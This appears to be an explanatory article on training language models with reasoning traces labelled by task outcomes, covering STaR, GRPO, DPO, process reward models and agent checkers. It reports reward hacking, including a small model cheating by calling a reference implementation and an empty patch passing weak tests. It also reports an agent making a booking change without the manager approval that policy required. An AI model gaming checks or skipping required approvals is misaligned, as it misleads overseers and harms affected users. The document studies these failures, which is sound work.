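# Training on reasoning traces labelled by task outcomes, and what the labels leave out

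## Reasoning traces, outcomes and labels

Training on outcome-labelled reasoning teaches a language model to do tasks using attempts made by that model or another one. The model attempting a task writes out its reasoning as it works. A checker, usually a program, then tests the result and records whether the task succeeded, often as a 1 or 0. Developers either train a model to imitate the successful attempts or reward the model that made them. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were trained this way, as were many coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands.

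Labelling reasoning traces by task outcome takes little human effort because nobody has to read the reasoning. As a result, a label can be correct about the outcome without showing whether the reasoning was good.

### One attempt, field by field

Moto is a Python library that simulates Amazon's cloud services so programmers can test their code without renting anything. In issue 6041 on its GitHub page, a user complained that one function ignored a filter. The user asked for the rules in one security group (a named set of firewall rules) and got two back, one of them from a different group.

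*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training data for coding agents, follows an agent through this issue. The agent gets the text of the complaint, a copy of the code from before the repair, and its tools, but not the developers' own repair or the test suite that will decide its label. It reproduces the bug and finds the line where the function reads its filters. The next thought in the trace, which a second model wrote and inserted, is to check how a neighbouring function in the same file reads its filters before going deeper. The agent finds that function with a text search and sees that it calls a different helper. It opens the helper, searches the directory, finds that many other functions use the same helper, and plans to replace the faulty function's call with a call to this one.

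The swap changes one line, the same one the developers changed. The old call looked for a field named exactly "Filter", but real requests have fields such as "Filter.1.Name". The lookup therefore came back empty, and later code skips filtering when it has no filter.

After the agent submits its change, the pipeline runs the issue's tests on the changed code and keeps the attempt only if they pass. The paper used only issues on which the developers' repair passes those tests, so the same one-line change should pass too. When the agent worked on this issue without the spliced-in thought, it looked in the wrong layer of the code, spent about a hundred steps rebuilding things there, and broke an existing test.

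Laid out as a record, the successful attempt looks like this:

| Part of the record | In the moto attempt | Does the label depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The complaint and the code before the repair | Yes, it settles which tests apply |
| Reasoning | "Check the neighbouring function", the plan to swap the call | No |
| Actions | Searches, file views, one edit | Only through the code they leave behind |
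| Tool results | Search output, file contents | No |
| Final patch | One changed line | Yes |
| Test run | The issue's tests on the changed code | Yes, it produces the label |
| Label | Pass (1) | |

The paper's notation also shows that the label depends only on the final patch. A trajectory τ is the issue followed by alternating responses and observations, and each response consists of some reasoning *c* and an action *a*. The label is *T*(patch(τ)), the result, 1 or 0, of running the test suite *T* on the trajectory's final patch. The reasoning *c* is not tested, so if somebody replaced every thought in the moto trace with unrelated text and left the patch alone, the label would still be 1.

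Published datasets have much the same structure. *SWE-rebench-OpenHands-Trajectories* (Trofimova, Shevtsov and colleagues, 2025) contains 67,074 attempts by one large model at real GitHub issues. Each row holds the conversation, the final patch, how the attempt ended, and a 1 or a 0 in a column called "resolved". According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* page, that number comes from running two groups of the repository's tests on the patch: tests that should go from failing to passing, and tests that passed before and should still pass.

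Two other columns in the dataset cover tests that the agent wrote itself, and they show how narrow "resolved" is. A test is valid if it fails before the developers' repair and passes after it. On one issue in the numpydoc library and another in sdf-xarray, the agent's patch passed a test it had written, but none of its tests was valid. The label is 1 for the numpydoc issue and 0 for the sdf-xarray issue, although the agent's grounds for thinking it had finished were equally bad both times.

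### The vocabulary

A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working on a task, before or between its actions and its final answer. Many papers call it a chain of thought. An *attempt*, or rollout, is one run of one model on one task, and a *trajectory* is the full record of an attempt: reasoning, actions, tool results and final answer. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) splits each step of a coding agent into a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the environment returns. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) distinguish text from actions by their effects. Text leaves the outside world unchanged, while an action fetches new information or changes something.

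The *checker*, also called a verifier or grader, is the program, model or person that assigns the *outcome label*, the record of whether an attempt achieved its task. A checker can mistakenly give a *false pass* to work that failed or a *false fail* to work that succeeded. Moto's repository already had a test for the function in question, but it could not catch the bug because it searches all the returned rules for a matching id and never counts them. A checker made of that test alone would give a false pass to an agent that had changed nothing. An agent that worked this out and submitted an empty patch on purpose would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting the checker instead of doing the task as intended.

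An *outcome reward* is a numerical training score for the result alone, and a *process reward* is one for individual steps. Zhang and colleagues' general formula for agents allows both, with one term on task completion, another for progress along the way, and zero otherwise. In the moto example, *From Patches to Trajectories* gives the search for the neighbouring function a progress score of 0.25 because it uncovered one of four useful facts then within the agent's reach. The paper uses the score to choose training data, not as a reward, but a process reward could have the same form. Scoring the step required working out what the useful facts were, while the outcome label needed only the tests.

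*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, trains a model on its own attempts, scored by an automatic check of the result. Training makes behaviour that scored well more likely and behaviour that scored badly less likely. *Distillation* fine-tunes one model, or trains it further on chosen examples, using traces written by another. *SWE-Master* (2026) used distillation. Two teacher models made between 3 and 12 attempts at each issue, and the student model's training data was drawn from those trajectories. Failed attempts can also be useful for training. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) collected 8,186 trajectories, exactly half of them successful, from 817 coding environments, and trained on comparisons as well as on imitation.

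Three similarly named measures of success recur in this literature. *pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent solves every task half of the time, with independent attempts, its pass@1 is 0.5, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and its pass^3 is 0.5³ = 0.125. Pass@3 is the relevant measure for someone who can check three attempts and keep a good one, while pass^3 is relevant for someone who needs the agent to succeed on all three. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest scores 0.5 on all three measures.

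### Why people want such data

In *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) base their case for reinforcement learning largely on the shortage of written-out reasoning. Text from the internet contains axioms, theorems, problems and answers, they argue, but rarely a complete step-by-step solution. Paying experts to write solutions is expensive, and it may not be practical at all for long tasks with many dead ends.

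Checking a result is often far cheaper. Once someone has written the moto tests, running them takes some computer time and no expert. A model can keep making attempts for as long as someone pays for the computing. Of the 67,074 attempts that Trofimova and colleagues collected, 32,161 succeeded, and the average attempt ran to 64 turns. It is hard to imagine anyone commissioning that many worked debugging sessions from human programmers. The *Openhands Trajectories* collection from Nebius, the company behind the dataset, already includes two models trained on that data.

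Those 32,161 successful traces cover only 3,792 distinct issues, or about eight and a half traces per issue. If a model never solves an issue, more attempts at it add no successful traces to imitate. In the pool of issues used for *From Patches to Trajectories*, one teacher model produced no passing patch for 70.2% of the issues, and the other produced none for 64.7%.

The practice also relies on a seldom-stated assumption that a trace that ended in success is worth imitating. This is reasonable on average, because good reasoning should succeed more often than bad. But the share of passing traces that contain unsound reasoning depends on how often the model reasons soundly, as well as on the checker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sound reasoning passes 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20%. If half of a model's attempts are sound, about 18% of its passing traces are unsound. If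 the tasks are hard for the model and only 5% of its attempts are sound, that figure rises to about 81%, with the same checker and the same label.

### History

In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method in which a model writes reasoning for questions with known answers and then trains on the reasoning that reached the right answer. The same year Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps on school-level maths problems, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues extended the comparison to competition mathematics. Large-scale RLVR followed with o1 in September 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Sang and colleagues credit R1 with showing that outcome rewards were sufficient to train reasoning, which greatly reduced the need for costly step-by-step supervision.

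### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who holds up a passing trace as a good one may mean any of these:

1. The task succeeded.
2. The reasoning was sound.
3. The written reasoning is what produced the result.

The label is direct evidence that the task succeeded, subject to the checker's mistakes, but at best indirect evidence that the reasoning was sound. *From Patches to Trajectories* gives an example. Suppose the moto agent had stated, before reading the relevant code, that the filter fails because the old call matches field names exactly. The statement is true and leads straight to the right repair, but nothing the agent had seen at that point supported it, and the paper's reviewing model would reject the step as a leap. An attempt containing that step could still fix the bug and deserve its pass. Such an attempt is an *unsound success*, meaning that it achieves the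 task and is correctly labelled as a pass, but its reasoning contains an error, a guess or a missing step.

Some tools for finding errors cannot, by construction, find any in a successful attempt. In the prompt for its judging model, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* defines a step as an error only if, among other things, it contributes to a wrong outcome or stops the agent from solving the task correctly. This definition is sensible for locating the cause of a failure.

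A single statistic can also mix these claims together. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 passing attempts by coding agents and classed 122 of them, or 10.7%, as "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent passed through a weak process. In 41 of the 122, the paper says, the agent made a partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps. Those look like false passes, in which the task had not succeeded, although the paper also describes all 122 as correct. In another 42, the agent reached a working patch by repeated trial and error, which is a weakness of method. A further 15 took a legitimate route that differed from the reference solutions, so there may be nothing wrong with them. The score measures the order and waste of an agent's actions, not the soundness of its written argument. The 10.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often reasoning is unsound, though it is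 good evidence that attempts with the same label can differ a great deal.

A task can succeed and the written reasoning can be sound even when that reasoning did not produce the result. The thought spliced into the moto trace is an example. It gives a sensible reason for looking at the neighbouring function, which is that this function is the closest relative and should reveal the standard pattern. But the step is actually there because the pipeline had given the second model, the curator, a fact to steer towards, which other models had worked out from the developers' repair. The curator was also instructed to write text that reads "as if a skilled developer wrote it from scratch".

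In the agent's unassisted attempt, by contrast, the thought at one step is empty, and the agent opens a file anyway. Something in the model's computation led to that action, but the trace contains no description of it.

Most traces are not curated, and it remains unclear whether the written reasoning led to the action. The same network produces both, and the action may depend on something the trace leaves out. A careful reader with access to the code can often tell whether an argument is sound, but cannot tell from reading alone whether the model acted on it. Testing that requires an intervention, such as changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

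## How one label trains a model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For any piece of text, calculus gives the direction to move the parameters to make the model more likely to write that text, and moving them the opposite way makes the text less likely. Someone training a model on labelled attempts therefore has to decide, for each attempt, which way to move the parameters and how far.

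Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from feedback, writes the update as

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π

Here θ stands for the parameters, π for the probability that the model gave to what it wrote, and ∇ log π for the direction that raises this probability. Ψ is a score for how good the result was. Training makes the text more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Tool results add no terms because the model didn't write them.

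*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts six training methods into this form. The methods differ in where the attempts come from and which number replaces Ψ.

### Keeping the successes

The simplest choice is Ψ = 1 for a pass and Ψ = 0 for a fail, which means fine-tuning on the successful attempts and discarding the rest. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and ten worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice common-sense questions. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, had the new model answer the questions again, and repeated this until the results stopped improving. The final model scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

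Zelikman and colleagues explicitly assume that reasoning which leads to a correct answer is better. But each of their questions had five options, so a random guess would be correct about one time in five, and the filter would then keep whatever reasoning came with it.

The loop also stalls on questions that the model never gets right. For these, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. This adds traces for hard questions to the data, and in their experiments it often raised accuracy. But each of these traces is a justification of a known answer, presented as the way the model found it, much like the thought that the curator spliced into the moto attempt.

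*Rejection sampling* usually means applying the same filter to several attempts per task. A developer can draw all the attempts once from the starting model, or keep drawing new ones from the model as it trains. DeepSeek's researchers found that the two methods gave similar results early in training, but that fresh attempts did clearly better later. By then, the model differed more from the starting model, which had written the stored attempts.

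### Why this is already reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on one's own successes sounds like imitation, and many people contrast it with reinforcement learning. The mathematics is nearly the same. Let *p*(τ) be the probability that the model produces attempt τ, and let *R*(τ) be its label, 1 or 0. The model's success rate is

J = Σ *p*(τ) *R*(τ)

summed over all possible attempts. To raise J, move the parameters along its gradient, Σ *R*(τ) ∇*p*(τ). Because ∇*p* equals *p* ∇log *p*, this is the same as

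∇J = Σ *p*(τ) *R*(τ) ∇log *p*(τ)

which is the average of *R* ∇log *p* over the attempts that the model makes. Nobody can list all possible attempts, but anyone can sample a few and take the average over those. The failures have *R* = 0 and drop out. Each success contributes ∇log *p*, which is exactly the direction that fine-tuning on it would take. So a single fine-tuning step on a model's own fresh successes is, apart from its size, a step of *policy-gradient* reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1.

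Zelikman and colleagues give this derivation and note that STaR only approximates it. STaR uses the model's most likely output where the formula uses random samples. It also takes many training steps on the same batch of attempts, so after the first step the attempts no longer come from the current model.

The plain 0/1 reward has no *baseline*, a reference level to compare each result with. If a model solves a task in seven attempts out of eight, all seven successes get full weight although there is little left to learn from them, and the one failure gets none. Subtracting a baseline *b*, so that Ψ = *R* − *b*, gives the failure a negative number. It does not change the average direction, because the probabilities of all attempts sum to 1:

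Σ *p* ∇log *p* = Σ ∇*p* = ∇1 = 0

With unlimited fresh attempts, training on successes alone would change the model in the same direction as training on successes and failures, because making successes more likely makes everything else less likely. The baseline helps because attempts are limited, and an estimate of that direction from eight attempts is much less noisy when it uses all eight.

### Preferring a success to a failure

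Another way to use failures is to pair each one with a success on the same task. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the model to raise the probability of the success relative to the failure. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* gives, the success gets +*c* and the failure gets −*c*, where

*c* = σ(β × [change in log-probability of the failure − change in log-probability of the success])

The changes are measured from a frozen reference copy of the model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start nothing has changed, so *c* = σ(0) = 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has widened the gap in favour of the success by 30 units of log-probability. Then *c* = σ(−3), or about 0.05, and the pair has almost no further effect.

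Two successes and six failures on one task make twelve pairs of one success and one failure, which can be built from stored attempts. A task whose attempts all have the same label makes no pairs. The pairs can also train a judge instead of the model that does the tasks. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes V-STaR, a successor to STaR that uses correct and incorrect solutions to train a verifier.

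### Grading attempts against each other

A good baseline for a task is the model's own success rate on it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the baseline. The *advantage* of attempt *i* is

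Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and this takes the place of Ψ. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation of a set of zeros and ones is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight come out like this:

| Successes in 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
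|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

When all eight agree, every reward equals the mean and the labels teach the model nothing. (The division would then be 0/0, so implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).)

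This happens often on hard tasks. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing all eight. The chance falls to 44% with sixteen attempts and to about 4% with sixty-four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task than other methods, because an attempt's advantage is calculated entirely by comparing it with other attempts at the same task.

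Training this way takes a lot of attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with GRPO and did not fine-tune it on examples first. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

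A rare success gets the largest advantage in the table, which is desirable if the success is real. In *Kevin* (2025), a project to train models to write code for graphics processors, a small model could rarely write a correct program and often called the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. The researchers concluded that these cheats were probably the only attempts with a positive reward, and that dividing by the standard deviation reinforced them disproportionately. One false pass among seven fails would get an advantage of +2.65 by the same calculation.

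GRPO also limits how much a batch can change the model. Once the probability of a token in a successful attempt has risen by more than a set factor since the model wrote it, that token stops contributing to the update. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

DeepSeek's researchers found that GRPO beat fine-tuning on newly generated successful traces, and they credited GRPO's ability to vary the size and sign of the update. I put less weight on that explanation than they do, because their GRPO runs also used a learned reward model, while the fine-tuning runs used a simple check of the answer.

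### The same number for every token

GRPO computes one advantage for each attempt and applies it to every token. Suppose the successful moto attempt earned +1.73 in its group. The search that found the neighbouring function would get +1.73, and so would a pointless directory listing. In a failed attempt, a correct early diagnosis gets the same −0.58 as the edit that broke the code. An outcome label doesn't show which steps deserve credit or blame for the result, so it leaves the problem of *credit assignment* unsolved.

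Repeated attempts solve part of this problem. If all eight attempts in the example begin by listing the directory, the contributions are 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which cancel to zero. If the listing happens to appear in both successes and only one failure, its net push is about +2.9, whether or not it helped. Only more attempts, in which the listing also appears in failures, will reduce that push.

Long attempts make this worse because one label covers more steps. *DeepSeekMath*'s formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a failed attempt of 1,000.

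### Estimating the credit for one step

Outcome labels can be used to assign credit to a single step, but this requires running more attempts. We stop an attempt just before the step and run eight continuations from there, letting the model choose its next step afresh each time. We then restore the original step and run eight continuations from just after it. If six of the first eight succeed and two of the second eight succeed, the step's credit is 2/8 − 6/8 = −0.5, meaning that taking it cut the model's chance of success from about 75% to about 25%.

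The credits for a whole attempt add up to the final label minus the success rate at the start, because the position after one step is the position before the next and the terms in between cancel. For a success on the task with two passes in eight, the sum is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is the numerator of the GRPO formula. GRPO gives the whole amount to every token, while step-level credit divides it among the steps.

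With eight continuations, the estimate of −0.5 has a standard error of about 0.22, so the true value could plausibly lie between −0.1 and −0.9. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. For an attempt of 64 turns, the average in the SWE-rebench collection, eight continuations from every position come to 512. They average about half the length of the attempt, so grading one attempt takes about as much computation as generating 260 new ones. Grading a coding agent also requires restoring its files and running programs to their state at each position.

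The credit measures how a step changes this model's chance of passing the check, not whether the step is sound. A correct idea may score badly if the model cannot carry it through, and an unsupported guess will score well if it happens to be right.

### Models that score steps

A *process reward model* is a second model that reads a task and a partial attempt and predicts a score for the latest step. Once trained, it can score an attempt without generating continuations, which takes less compute.

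Newer methods have replaced the early versions, though researchers still use their data. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues used human judgements of steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports that, in their work, training on outcomes alone needed few labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, and that feedback on steps substantially reduced the errors in traces. Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on the steps of maths solutions. The annotators stopped at the first error in each solution, so the data contain almost nothing about how a model recovers from a mistake. People also misjudge steps, and *DeepSeekMath* cites a report that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

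Math-Shepherd then removed the need for annotators. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as estimating whether a step is correct from whether continuations sampled after it can reach the right final answer. This makes it practical to label steps in bulk, but the labels still depend indirectly on outcomes, so they don't reliably separate a sound step from one that tends to lead to a pass.

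### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without them

In 2024 DeepSeek's researchers found that, in tests with a small model, GRPO did better on maths with step scores than with outcome scores. A year later the company trained R1-Zero without a process reward model. The reward was the sum of two rule-based parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for this design. Learned reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. The developers also suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model could discover.

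*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists further reasons from the R1 paper's account of failed early attempts. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A related attempt to search through partial solutions failed because the model meant to guide the search was difficult to train.

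These reports describe problems in one project, and DeepSeek did not publish a controlled comparison with them. But later stages of the project support the worry about reward hacking. The developers used learned reward models for general requests, such as writing, but confined the preference-based ones to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to hacking. R1's reward also depended partly on its reasoning text. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so for R1 the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance in exchange for readable traces.

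### Combining outcome and step rewards

Three papers from 2026 compare step scores with outcome rewards or test the two together. All three use GRPO or a closely related method on maths problems.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to predict *h*, the chance that a step makes the attempt go wrong given that everything before it was right. The chance that the attempt is still on course after step *t*, written *S*(*t*), is the product of all the (1 − *h*) so far. The reward for the step is

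log *S*(*t*) − log *S*(*t* − 1) = log(1 − *h*(*t*))

If a step cuts the chance from 0.75 to 0.25, its reward is log(1/3), or about −1.1. This reward is similar to the credit from continuations, but it is learned. Each reward is a difference in the log of the chance, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding such differences to an outcome reward leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged.

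The guarantee does not protect against a scoring model that is wrong, but this design seems to have held up better than older ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained on two earlier kinds of process reward, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the outputs became repetitive. With their own reward, accuracy kept improving. Averaged over their six benchmarks, accuracy was 43.7% after training on outcomes alone, 48.5% with their step rewards alone, and 49.7% with both. Some of these benchmarks are very small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, the step rewards alone beat the combination by 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three questions. The step-only runs used no answer key during reinforcement learning, but the scoring model had learned from Math-Shepherd's labels, which were derived from an answer key.

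In this scheme an attempt that has gone wrong stays wrong. Gan and colleagues object that models often catch their own mistakes. Their method, *reasoning state propagation*, predicts two probabilities for each step, those of a *break*, in which valid reasoning becomes invalid, and a *repair*, in which invalid reasoning becomes valid again. Suppose the reasoning so far is valid with probability 0.9, and the next step has a break probability of 0.5 and a repair probability of 0.1. The probability that the reasoning is valid after that step is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. If the model then corrects itself, in a step with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, the probability rises to 0.46 × 0.95 + 0.54 × 0.7 = 0.82. Human step labels train these validity probabilities at intermediate steps, and outcome labels train the final one. Because each probability depends on those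 before it, training on the outcome also adjusts the estimates for earlier steps.

Gan and colleagues then used the step scores only on questions where every attempt failed, because those give GRPO no training signal. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 59.2% before training, 63.0% with GRPO alone and 65.4% with the step scores added. All of the gain from adding the scores came from AIME, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. Average accuracy on the other five benchmarks fell very slightly. This pattern makes sense if the scores help mainly on questions the model would otherwise never solve, but it also means that the result depends heavily on one benchmark. A conventional process reward model, used in the same way, lowered the average to 59.0%, below the untrained model.

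In another experiment, they trained a version of their scoring model on outcome labels alone. It was 0.2 points behind the full version at picking the best of several finished solutions, but 9.6 points behind at finding the faulty step in a solution.

Palandye and colleagues report a much larger advantage for process rewards. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, scoring each attempt by the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution. The model reached 63.7% accuracy, against 53.8% with outcome rewards. When they combined the two rewards, giving the process reward 90%, 50% and 10% of the weight, accuracy was 61.1%, 57.4% and 49.3%, the last of which is lower than with outcome rewards alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers call the differences indicative.

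The paper's abstract also claims that the process-trained model's reasoning is more valid, but its results suggest the opposite. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of that model's traces were valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 60% for the model trained on a mixture with 90% process reward. The paper defines the process reward as one number for the whole attempt, so it doesn't credit particular steps. It may have improved accuracy simply because failed attempts can receive different scores under a graded reward, but all get the same pass/fail label.

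| Study | Outcome reward only | Process reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, six benchmarks | 43.7% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Gan and colleagues, six benchmarks | 63.0% | not tested | 65.4% |
| Palandye and colleagues, 0.5 billion parameters, one benchmark | 53.8% | 63.7% | 49.3% to 61.1% |

The rows use different models and tests, so results can only be compared within a row. They suggest that adding a carefully built step score to an outcome label can help training, while a poor one can harm it. DeepSeek's caution was reasonable for the process reward models of its time. None of the three studies trained an agent on long tasks with tools, where step-level credit should matter most.

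### Choosing a method

The choice of training method depends largely on how much computation each attempt takes. A maths attempt needs only the model and a quick comparison of answers, so it is practical to sample sixteen per question and discard groups whose attempts all get the same label. An attempt at a software issue may need its own copy of the code, dozens of tool calls and a full test run. Fine-tuning on successes and DPO can both reuse stored attempts, which makes them attractive when each attempt takes a lot of computation, although stored attempts become less useful as the model changes.

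The choice of training method also depends on which failures are available. A developer who has only successful traces, perhaps from another company's model, can do little more than imitate them. A developer who has both successes and failures on the same tasks can use DPO. GRPO needs tasks that the current model solves only some of the time, and the set of suitable tasks changes during training as the model begins to solve hard tasks and stops failing easy ones. For a task that the model never solves, the developer needs an easier version, a hint, traces from a stronger model, or a step score that can distinguish better failures from worse ones.

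On short tasks, one label for the whole attempt is usually good enough, because there are few steps to divide the credit among and repeating an attempt takes little compute. On long tasks, estimating credit at every step soon takes too much compute, but a developer can estimate it at a few chosen points. Running eight continuations from each of four evenly spaced points in a 64-turn attempt takes about as much compute as 16 to 20 full attempts. This is enough to find the stretch where the attempt went wrong, if not the exact step.

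Developers also combine these methods in sequence. DeepSeek began R1 by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, because R1-Zero's traces had been hard to follow. It then ran reinforcement learning, used rejection sampling to collect data for another round of fine-tuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

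## Defining success for an agent's task

All of these training methods take the label as given. For a maths question, the label comes from comparing the model's answer with an answer key. When an agent changes a hotel booking, the result is instead a change in some records, which it could often have reached in several ways. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the final records should look like and how to check them.

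*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two conditions for trusting such a check. *Task validity* means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability that the designers want to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the checker passes an attempt if and only if the task succeeded, so false passes and false fails both violate it. The moto issue would lose task validity if the agent could copy the developers' fix from the repository's history. The bug would be gone and the tests would correctly pass, but training on that attempt would reinforce copying.

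### Four kinds of checker

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides graders into code, models and people. Code can run what the agent made or inspect the records the agent changed. These two checks catch different mistakes, so it helps to treat them separately.

An *executable test* runs the agent's product and checks what happens. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes a benchmark for command-line work in which each task is a folder with an instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer system in software) and a test script. The tests for the moto issue work similarly. Executable tests take few resources to run, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. The next section discusses audits that look for these gaps in coding benchmarks.

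Code checks can also be shallow. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of workflows with documents and spreadsheets, has 1,257 yes/no checks for 200 tasks. About 93% of them check that a file exists, has a valid format or contains some required content. A report could pass all of these and still be badly argued, so the benchmark also uses a language model to judge qualities such as meaning and organisation.

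A *final-state check* compares the records after the agent has stopped with the expected ones. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the checks test whether particular database records exist, are absent or have the expected values. The weakness of this method is that the label doesn't reflect how the agent reached the final state. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) criticises earlier tests of computer-using agents for this weakness. An agent can pass even if it opens a colleague's private file on its way to the right result, as long as reading the file changes no record.

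Final-state checks also need a world whose state a program can read, and building one is a lot of work. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, give the example of AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and people. AppWorld took 14 months to build and required about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, another 40,000 for the benchmark, and some 1,800 unit tests.

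For a *rubric scored by a model*, somebody writes criteria and a language model marks an attempt against them. This works for things that code can't easily test, such as whether a summary is accurate. In *EverydayBench* (2026), an attempt passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no criterion scores below 3. The judging model considers a failed direct test as evidence, but the failure doesn't settle the result, because a single broken citation may matter little to a long report. This rule is sensible for a report but would be a poor one for a refund, where one wrong record can make the whole job wrong.

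*Acceptance by a person* can catch problems that nobody wrote down in advance. It is also slow and expensive, especially when a trajectory runs to hundreds of steps. And it depends on which person. An auditor with access to the records can find a mistake that a customer, who sees only the conversation, has no way of noticing. (Users' reactions and results that arrive much later have problems of their own, which a later section covers.)

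| Checker | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable test | Whether a product behaves correctly on chosen cases | Cases nobody wrote a test for | Writing good tests | Code, data processing |
| Final-state check | Wrong, missing and extra changes to records | The route, and anything outside the records | Building a resettable world | Bookings, refunds, access rights |
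| Rubric scored by a model | Meaning, completeness, tone | Facts missing from what the model reads | A model call per attempt, and checks against human judgement | Reports, explanations |
| Acceptance by a person | Unforeseen problems | Whatever the person can't see or has no time to read | Expert time | High stakes, and checking the other checkers |

### ThinkingBox, from task to label

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft sandbox for agents that handle requests from customers and staff. Its benchmark has 507 tasks at five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consultancy. The agent talks to a simulated user, reads and changes records through tools, and must follow the company's written policy.

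A task has five parts:

x = (b₀, g, T, U, C)

Here b₀ is the initial state of the company's records, g is the user's goal, T is the set of tools, and U is the simulated user, a language model that gives out certain facts only when the agent asks for them. C is a list of checks that neither the agent nor the simulated user can see.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes how one agent task went wrong. A traveller asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy says a manager must approve first. Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It updated the room, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller, who would probably have been pleased, that the change was done.

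When a conversation ends, the sandbox extracts the *side effects*, the lasting changes that the agent made:

e = Δₓ(s₀, s_end, ρ)

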